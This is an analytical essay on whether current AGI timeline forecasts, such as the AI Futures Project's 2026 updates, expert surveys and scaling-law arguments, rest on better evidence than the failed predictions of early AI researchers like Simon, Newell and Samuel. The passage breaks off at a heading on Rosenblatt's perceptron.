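# Do today's AGI forecasts rest on evidence that earlier AI forecasters lacked?

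## The question, the forecasts and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Researchers have predicted dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and the early dates passed without it. Today's forecasters say they have evidence that their predecessors lacked: formulas that link a model's size to its errors, records of how fast computing power grows, test scores plotted over years, and the revenue of the companies that sell the systems. Some people accept that this evidence is new in kind. Others say that every generation of optimists had impressive new results to point to, and that today's forecasters are doing the same. A third group agrees that the evidence is new but denies that it can show when AGI will arrive.

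In 1962 the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Good reasoned that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times more could probably produce the equal of a human baby, and a little more again a baby Newton. That machine could then be educated and asked to design a better one. Good put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He offered the year as a guess, "for what it is worth", and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past predictions, list it among those that rest simply on the forecaster's feelings. By 1970 Good had moved his date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

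The current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular estimates of when AI will reach various milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As in Good's argument, the mechanism is machines improving machines, but the support is different. The group extrapolated several recent data series and relied most on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed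 that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The newer date has measurements behind it, but outsiders cannot check the most influential one. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same month, OpenAI published fuller data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar metric.

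### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work". Another definition scores systems against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, which gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its GPT-5 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by an economic change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, whatever the system's abilities.

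Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than AGI as defined above, which requires only most tasks, covers only cognitive work and sets no condition on price. An earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI differently, to mean machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

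Forecasts from a single survey can differ by decades depending on which question the researchers are asked. AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016, and it published its latest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042. Asked when machines could automate every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The gap was wider in the previous round, when the two years were 2047 and 2116.

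This gap is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably fill every occupation, so the two questions ought to get similar answers. The survey team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large, though wording and definitions may explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. Deployment can be slow (productivity gains from electrifying American factories trailed first adoption by two to four decades), but the question as Portfolio reports it was about when automation becomes possible, so I expect deployment explains only some of the gap. The change of wording moves the date by 56 years, while the HLMI date moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, over the eight years of AI progress between the first round and the latest.

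The survey's sample is also limited. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at those venues.

### Where the forecasts stand

The most carefully specified AGI forecast comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that,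 before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, resolves its AGI questions by its own published criteria, which are easier to meet.

| Forecast | When made | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, given no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
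| Metaculus (in Sarma and colleagues) | early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | about 2033 |
| AI researchers (in Portfolio) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition, given that it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Without that assumption, someone who held all these medians would put the chance of AGI at 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

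Of these forecasts, Metaculus's has moved earlier by the most; in 2020 it was about 2070. Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting sites tend to give early dates, because a question needs narrow, checkable criteria to be resolvable, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. Metaculus's own questions also differ in how much they require. In July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

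The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved fastest within 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August he still gave the harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, even odds of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters in the group thought it likely in 2027. The August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. One can read the new dates as a reasonable response to surprising data, but the model was badly off less than three months after its release, and the November dates partly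 reuse it. The AI commentator Zvi, who also expects fast progress, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

There is some reason to think the slower forecasters are too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he judges his own numbers too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives another example. It asked for the longest software task, in human working time, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours,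 and before the survey closed METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. But this error concerns a few months of progress on one test. The panel may still be right about AGI, and how much the error should change a forecast for AGI depends on how the test relates to it.

### How past forecasts behaved

Armstrong and Sotala's study is the usual source for the claim that AGI is always twenty years away. They began with 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year of even odds. The years scattered widely, and gaps of fifty years between one expert and another were common, but there was a bump: 34 of the 95 lay 16 to 25 years ahead of the day the forecaster spoke. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. (The authors also tested the joke that forecasters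 expect AI just before their own deaths. It failed: only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.)

If forecasters in 1965 and in 2005 both say "twenty years", nothing learned in between has changed the answer, and the evidence they cite probably doesn't produce the date. The same may be true of present forecasts. When they answered, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed were 18 years from their HLMI date, the superforecasters 21 and the panel's experts 24, all inside the old window. But nearly two thirds of the historical predictions fell outside that window, and the lead in the AI Impacts surveys has not stayed constant. It was 45 years in 2016. The AI Futures dates are far outside the window.

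The study's other famous finding, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how a forecaster reached a date, and had misread the label "expert authority" as "expert". This put the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts, the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mix-up. Armstrong then recounted by group and found that 54% of predictions by people working on AGI specifically fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are not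 very reliable, but the groups do seem to predict differently.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of a collection first compiled by contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sotala's employer. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search by people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

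People who publish a date tend to be those with an exciting one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, found in a comparison it describes as cursory that surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements from similar groups. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is consistent with this. Only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Not everyone in the field shared the optimism of early pioneers such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

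### Demonstrations, trends and thresholds

Forecasters rely on three different things when they argue for a date, and an example from outside AI may help to distinguish them. A girl is learning to swim, and her family wants to know when she will be able to swim across a lake 1,500 metres wide.

Suppose a girl is training to swim across a lake. One Sunday she swims 500 metres in a pool. That is a **demonstration**, a single result that shows she can do it once but not how fast she is improving. Her father then records her longest swim every week and finds that it grows by 50 metres each time. With this **measured trend**, he can predict 550 metres for next Sunday and soon learn if he is wrong. If the trend holds, she will swim 1,500 metres in 20 weeks. To conclude that she can then cross the lake, he also needs a **threshold assumption**, that anyone who can swim 1,500 metres in a pool can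 cross it. The lake is cold and has no wall to hold on to, so he can't test that assumption by recording more pool swims.

An AI program that wins a game or proves a theorem is a demonstration. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Plotting it for successive models gives a measured trend. The threshold assumption is what converts such a trend into a date for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala criticize an argument they call "Moore's law hence AI", in which AI arrives once computers match the brain in, for example, operations per second. They distinguish grind, which is progress from steady work and money, from insight, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. A hardware trend predicts grind, but it gives a date for AI only if no further insight is needed, and forecasters often don't show that.

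Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can check it against new data every few months, whereas those who guessed a year for AGI had to wait decades. This matters because experts judge best when they get quick feedback, as Armstrong and Sotala note from the psychology of expertise. But the new data test only the trend, not the assumption about how far it must go to reach AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new Anthropic model impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change brings the date forward by about six months, with no change in the trend.

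The same distinction separates the people in the dispute. Those who call the evidence new in kind mostly mean that they can draw on trends, while Good was guessing. Those who see another round of new results doubt that the difference is so large, since earlier optimists also had impressive demonstrations and sometimes curves. The remaining critics accept the curves but dispute the threshold. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than the benchmark curves imply, and that the gap is growing.

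## The case that today's forecasters have a new kind of evidence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known defence of trend-based AGI forecasts in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He wrote that the few people who foresaw GPT-4 had noticed that models improved steadily as companies trained them with more computing power, and had assumed this would continue.

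The heads of the leading companies reason the same way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as companies add computing power and training tasks. He helped document this pattern, which researchers call scaling laws, and wrote that its continuation is "not certain, but now has a decade-long track record supporting it". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

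The AI researcher Sam Bowman came closest to saying that the evidence is new in kind. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Bowman called such precise prediction unusual in the history of software and even in modern AI research. He added that it helps research teams win funding for training runs that cost many millions of dollars. Altman and Amodei need that funding too. This financial interest is a reason to look hard at any step that only the companies can check, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

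### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from their statements, it runs as follows.

1. Researchers measure the inputs to AI. The evidence is the record of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
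2. Performance follows the inputs by a known regularity. Scaling laws support this step.
3. Companies can afford to keep increasing the inputs for some years. The evidence is their spending and the data centres they are building.
4. Performance is nearing levels that matter. Benchmark scores and time horizons support this step.
5. Buyers confirm that the systems are useful. The evidence is revenue.

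If all five steps hold, AGI could plausibly arrive while the inputs are still growing fast, which Aschenbrenner took to mean this decade. Some of the steps are better supported than others.

Aschenbrenner estimated that two inputs to AI progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each grow about threefold a year, which together raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year. The figures for training compute come from public estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because the leading companies have stopped publishing their gains, so outsiders have to infer them from prices and scattered papers. Aschenbrenner also counted a third input, which he called "unhobbling": letting a model reason step by step, use tools or check its own work. He thought these gains were about as large as the others, but they have no agreed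 measure, and he admitted that they are hard to put on the same scale.

Prices can also mislead. Altman wrote that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner put the same drop at four- to sixfold. Altman may have been thinking of a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o, but a forecaster who used the wrong figure would be off by a factor of 25 or more.

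The best evidence that AI performance improves regularly with scale is a prediction made in advance. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from experiments that used only 0.1% of its training compute, as Lockwood records in his notes on scaling laws. But Bowman described what the laws predict as "coarse-but-useful" measures, and a forecaster can't tell from a coarse measure which jobs a model will be able to do. Aschenbrenner replied that particular skills scale smoothly too, and gave the example of coding problems, on which OpenAI found a consistent trend across a millionfold range of compute. He added that finding such a trend is usually a matter of choosing the right graph. That weakens his reply, because it is much easier to find a straight line if you can choose the graph after seeing the results.

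The length of the record also depends on what one counts. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws. The laws for language models first appeared in 2020, so he is presumably including earlier, less formal observations that larger networks perform better.

**Funding.** Aschenbrenner's most original argument comes at this step. He used to think it a fallacy to expect AGI in his own decade, because a forecaster who doesn't know what AGI requires should spread the probability over many decades. He changed his mind because he came to think that the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI needs, and the world moves through the possible amounts much faster in some decades than in others.

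As a simplified example, suppose AGI needs between 0 and 20 more orders of magnitude of effective compute (an order of magnitude is a tenfold increase), with every value equally likely. At the height of Moore's law, the long-running rise in the power of computer chips, computing power gained 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, which would give a 5% to 7.5% chance of reaching AGI within ten years. Aschenbrenner expected more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, and a gain of ten would raise the chance to 50%. He then expected growth to slow sharply in the early 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once it reaches a noticeable share of the economy. On this view, AGI comes either fairly soon or perhaps much later.

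The argument is a good answer to the charge that forecasters just assume their own era is special. But the 50% depends on the assumed range as much as on the growth. If the range is 0 to 40, the chance halves to 25%, and nobody has measured the range. The argument also works only if enough effective compute will eventually produce AGI, whatever ideas are missing. Aschenbrenner himself saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as companies ran out of internet text to train on. Companies have since turned to training models on problems with checkable answers, which lets the models generate much of their own practice material.

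Aschenbrenner linked growth in compute to levels of ability by comparing models to children. He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by a similar factor again by the end of 2027, producing another jump of the same size that would take models to the level of experts. He called such comparisons "difficult and flawed", but his step from the trend to AGI depends mostly on them. Multiplying compute by the same factor may not add the same number of school years, particularly since children learn many things that no exam covers.

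His shorter-range forecasts did better. In mid-2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions on which specialists score about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two, and they outscored the specialists by the end of that year. This is decent evidence that he could read the trend, but it is weak evidence for or against the threshold assumption.

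Customers who keep paying for an AI system test it in a way that a laboratory demonstration does not. Altman observed that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that people use much more of it as a result. Amodei reported that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. But people pay for plenty of software that is nowhere near AGI. Aschenbrenner also expected revenue to lag, because companies must rebuild the way they work around each intermediate model. If he is right, poor sales would not be evidence against AGI being near, so good sales can't be strong evidence for it. Revenue matters more to the funding step, since it helps pay for the next round of training.

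### If today's methods are not enough

Many sceptics accept the trends but think that large language models can't become AGI without a new paradigm, a change of method as big as the ones that produced them. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander granted this for the sake of argument and asked how long the wait would be.

He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In a common version, the chance that the wait exceeds another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). Alexander doesn't write the formula out, but it gives his figures. The chance that the wait is over reaches 25% when *x* is a third of *t*. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years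 old by his count, so there is a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within a little over five years. Even someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should therefore take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Lindy's law, however, uses only the age of the last advance, so it includes none of the new evidence. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967. A forecaster who applied the rule nine years later, in 1976, would have got the same answer as Alexander: a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years, and even odds by 1985. The next landmark on the list is from 2010. The rule gave a wait at least that long about a 21% chance, so this example doesn't refute it.

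Alexander's other points do use something new. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he thinks most of that time went into scaling up. Companies now have the computing power, so they could train a promising new design at full size almost at once. A researcher with a good idea in 1976 had nothing comparable. Alexander also points out that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. These are reasons to expect a shorter delay between an idea and its use, and perhaps more ideas, but they don't show that one new idea would be enough.

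### The argument from generality

The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s, proved theorems in symbolic logic and did nothing else. Its proofs gave no reason to expect that it would soon translate French. Today, one model writes code, proves theorems, translates, and answers questions about law and biology. Amodei lists large gains over four years in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation, as well as in coding.

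This breadth supports a forecast in two ways. First, the skills came from one general training method rather than a separate program for each field, so a company that trains a better model usually improves all of them. With the early programs, more work on proving theorems improved only the theorem prover. Second, a trend on one test is more informative, because a forecaster has some reason to think that untested skills are improving too.

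Claims of generality are not new. Newell and Simon named one of their programs the General Problem Solver. But a person had to translate each problem into the program's notation, whereas a language model takes the problem in ordinary words. Much of the intelligence needed to solve a problem with the earlier program went into that translation.

A better objection is that today's models are broad because their training text is broad. The internet contains code, proofs, legal opinions and biology textbooks, so a system that learns to predict internet text will pick up something of each. The question is whether models do well in many fields because they have learned ways of thinking that carry over to new problems, or because their training covered those fields. If it is mostly coverage, models should fail on problems their training didn't cover, however well they do elsewhere.

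Some evidence suggests that models' abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, when researchers put a dictionary and grammar materials into its input. Aschenbrenner reports that it did about as well as a person learning from the same materials. He adds that the model could use the language only while the materials were in its input, because there was no good way to turn what it had learned into lasting knowledge, as a human student does with practice.

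Tests of unfamiliar problems have given mixed results. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In early 2025 people averaged 60% on it, while every model tested scored under 5%. Models have since improved greatly on puzzles of this kind, so that failure did not show a permanent limit. Also in 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when given the algorithm for solving it. This looks like a failure to apply knowledge, since a person who understood the instructions should be able to follow them, but companies have since replaced those models.

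Long projects are the most instructive case. Aschenbrenner explained in 2024 that models lost their way on long tasks partly because the internet holds few records of someone's reasoning over a month of work. Companies then trained models on longer tasks with checkable results, and the models' time horizons grew. This was real progress, but it fits the coverage explanation quite well, because the engineers found a gap in the training and filled it. Such gaps are harder to fill where nobody can quickly check the answer, as in choosing a research question or a business strategy. Optimists reply that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to the others at least a little. If they carry over well, the gap matters much less, so the two sides should probably be trying to measure how well they carry over.

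Readers of Alexander's post argued about the same thing in the Astral Codex Ten comments. One held that models are good at applying a known pattern to new cases but systematically bad at finding a new kind of pattern. Another replied with an example from a story they were writing. After reading how souls work in the story's invented society, a chatbot pointed out that by this doctrine the heroine was not her parents' child, which the writer had already thought of but hadn't told the chatbot. This is one anecdote, and the same commenter found every other chatbot "dumb as a brick".

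Generality shows that today's systems are not a collection of separate tricks, and a forecaster in 1956 could not have said that of the programs of the time. It also shows that companies can often fix a weakness with more training of a similar kind, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. Amodei's claim covers the skills that people can measure, and a job may depend on others.

### Which version survives

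Today's results are more impressive than earlier ones, but this is the weakest argument that today's forecasters have a new kind of evidence. The Logic Theorist was also more impressive than anything before it, so this doesn't refute the objection that every generation had new results.

The strongest version of this case is that forecasters can now check their forecasts against numbers every year, which nobody could do with I. J. Good's guess. Aschenbrenner's essay predicted growth rates for several years ahead, so *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) could score it in May 2026, well before the forecast fell due. Amodei's forecasts can be checked in a similar way. In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected three years earlier, give or take a year or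 two. Readers can compare that with his 2023 statement that a model able to pass for a well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years away.

This version of the argument answers the objection as long as the earlier optimists lacked such numbers, and a few of them did have curves for computer hardware. But it supports less than its defenders often suppose. In the same comment thread, a sceptic asked for careful comparisons with the many failed predictions of the past and a reason why the same blind spots can't recur. Another reader replied that AGI forecasts extrapolate progress already under way, so the sceptic has to explain why it should stop. That is a fair reply about next year's scores, but the date of AGI also depends on the threshold assumption. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) gives Amodei's confidence in a "country of geniuses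 in a data center" within ten years as 90%. He will have reason to lower that figure long before 2036 if compute or test scores stop growing, but his forecast could still be wrong if they keep growing.

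## The case that earlier optimists had fresh evidence too

Early AI forecasters also had new evidence. In the second half of the 1950s, researchers wrote a program that proved theorems and another that got better at checkers by playing against itself, and they simulated a machine that learned to tell simple pictures apart. Nothing quite like these systems had existed before. All three worked, but most of the forecasts people based on them failed.

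### The Logic Theorist and the predictions of 1957

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backward from the theorem it had to prove. It could substitute new terms for the letters in a known theorem and check whether the result matched the goal. It could also look for a known theorem of the form "A implies the goal" and then try to prove A. When the goal had the form "A implies C", it could find a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". Newell, Shaw and Simon added heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but don't always work. One heuristic made the program skip known theorems that looked too different from the goal.

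For example, the program proved "if p implies not-p, then not-p", which means that a statement implying its own falsehood is false. It took the axiom "if A or A, then A", put not-p in place of A, and got "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

The team gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38 of them. It found about half of those proofs in under a minute and most of the rest within five minutes, while a few took 15 to 45 minutes. For one theorem, it found a neater proof than the one Whitehead and Russell had published. The team published its results in February 1957 in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*.

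Nine months later, on 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The printed version, by Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, listed the evidence, and the blog Conversable Economist reprints much of it. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. A third played a fair game of checkers, several knew the rudiments of chess, and a computer in Illinois composed music using the counterpoint of Palestrina. Simon and Newell warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". But "on the basis of these developments", and of the speed of research, they made four predictions for the next ten years:

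- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

None of this had clearly happened by 1967. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though whether that counts as important is a matter of taste. Programs never became the usual form for theories in psychology. Simon and Newell also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but they gave no date.

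Unlike Good's guess, this evidence consisted of working programs from several institutions, along with a claim about the pace of progress. But the optimists put no numbers on that pace, such as how much harder the problems solved by programs in 1957 were than those solved in 1955, so nobody could extrapolate the progress or notice it slowing. In this report's terms, they had demonstrations and an impression of a trend.

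Their own definition of an ill-structured problem shows where the inference went wrong. They called a problem ill-structured if its essential variables were words and symbols, if its goal was vague, or if nobody had a practical algorithm for it. They said most executive decisions were ill-structured, and gave drafting a sick-leave policy as one example. The Logic Theorist dealt with symbols and worked without an efficient algorithm, but its goal was exact, since a string of symbols either is a proof of the theorem or isn't. The goals were also exact in checkers and chess, and nearly exact for motors built to a specification. Only the music had a vague goal, and there the rules of counterpoint greatly narrowed the choices. Almost all their evidence therefore came from problems with exact goals, while the forecast also covered problems with vague ones.

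Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, attacked the paper at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a chapter on Simon that Bellman also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one.

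Simon never took the predictions back. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and he may have thought that getting the direction right mattered more than being thirty years off. An error that large would matter to someone using a forecast to plan for AGI.

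### Combinatorial explosion

The main technical reason the early programs did not go further was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a theorem prover has ten possible moves at every step, a three-step proof lies among 1,000 sequences, which a 1957 computer could search, but a ten-step proof lies among ten billion.

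Heuristics help a great deal, but they only postpone the problem. If good rules of thumb cut the ten moves at each step to three, a ten-step search shrinks from ten billion sequences to 59,049, but a twenty-step search still has about 3.5 billion. Likewise, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps deeper when there are ten moves at each step, and about twelve or thirteen deeper when there are three. The Logic Theorist's creators noticed a similar pattern in its running time, which rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in the proof.

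Each tenfold increase in computing let a search program look one more step ahead, which resembles Sam Altman's rule that a model's intelligence goes up by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in resources. Progress can continue under such a rule as long as someone keeps multiplying the resources. The date of success depends on how many more steps the goal requires, and in 1957 nobody knew how many steps separated an exercise in a logic book from an important new theorem.

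### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, understood these limits better than most people. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His own computer, an IBM 704, took about 2.4 milliseconds to evaluate one position, and he usually allowed it 30 seconds a move, enough for at most 12,500 positions.

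So the program looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was by multiplying numerical features of the board by weights and adding the results. The most important feature was the difference in pieces, with a king counting for one and a half ordinary pieces. The program then worked backward from these scores, assuming that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for it, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

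Samuel tried two ways of making the program improve. In rote learning, it stored positions it had met, along with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score and in effect looked six moves ahead. In what he called learning by generalization, two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights to shrink the difference between its estimate of a position and the score it got from looking further ahead, while Beta kept its weights fixed. In the revised version, when Alpha won a majority of games, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

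This worked. In the first seven games of one series, the program's play was "extremely poor". By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to beat the person who had programmed it. However, the generalizing version was good in the middle game but weak in the opening, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

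Samuel's own forecast was modest. He concluded that such learning schemes could greatly outperform an average person and might eventually be economical for real-life problems. He listed the conditions that made checkers suitable, including a definite goal and definite, known rules, and remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules. He wrote that each new application would need new programming, and he thought his tests on checkers had "reached the stage of diminishing returns".

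Other people went well beyond this. Before IBM showed the program on television in February 1956, its president, Thomas Watson, predicted that the demonstration would add fifteen points to the share price, and it did, according to University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer's account. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM wrongly described as one of the country's foremost players. Nealey lost by a beginner's mistake, moving his last defender off the back row. Schaeffer's own program later showed that Samuel's had then blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. A year or so later Samuel reported great improvement in *Some Studies in Machine Learning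 Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but conceded that the program still couldn't outplay masters.

The correction reached far fewer people than the victory had, and for two decades writers kept saying that computers had mastered checkers. Bellman, who had mocked Simon and Newell for their optimism, was among those who got it wrong. In 1965 he thought it safe to predict that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 1992, an official of Canada's research council explained a rejected grant application to Schaeffer by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, became world champion in 1994. In April 2007, more than forty years after Bellman's prediction, the University of Alberta announced that Schaeffer's project had solved checkers, a game with exact rules and about 5 × 10^20 positions.

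### Rosenblatt's perceptron

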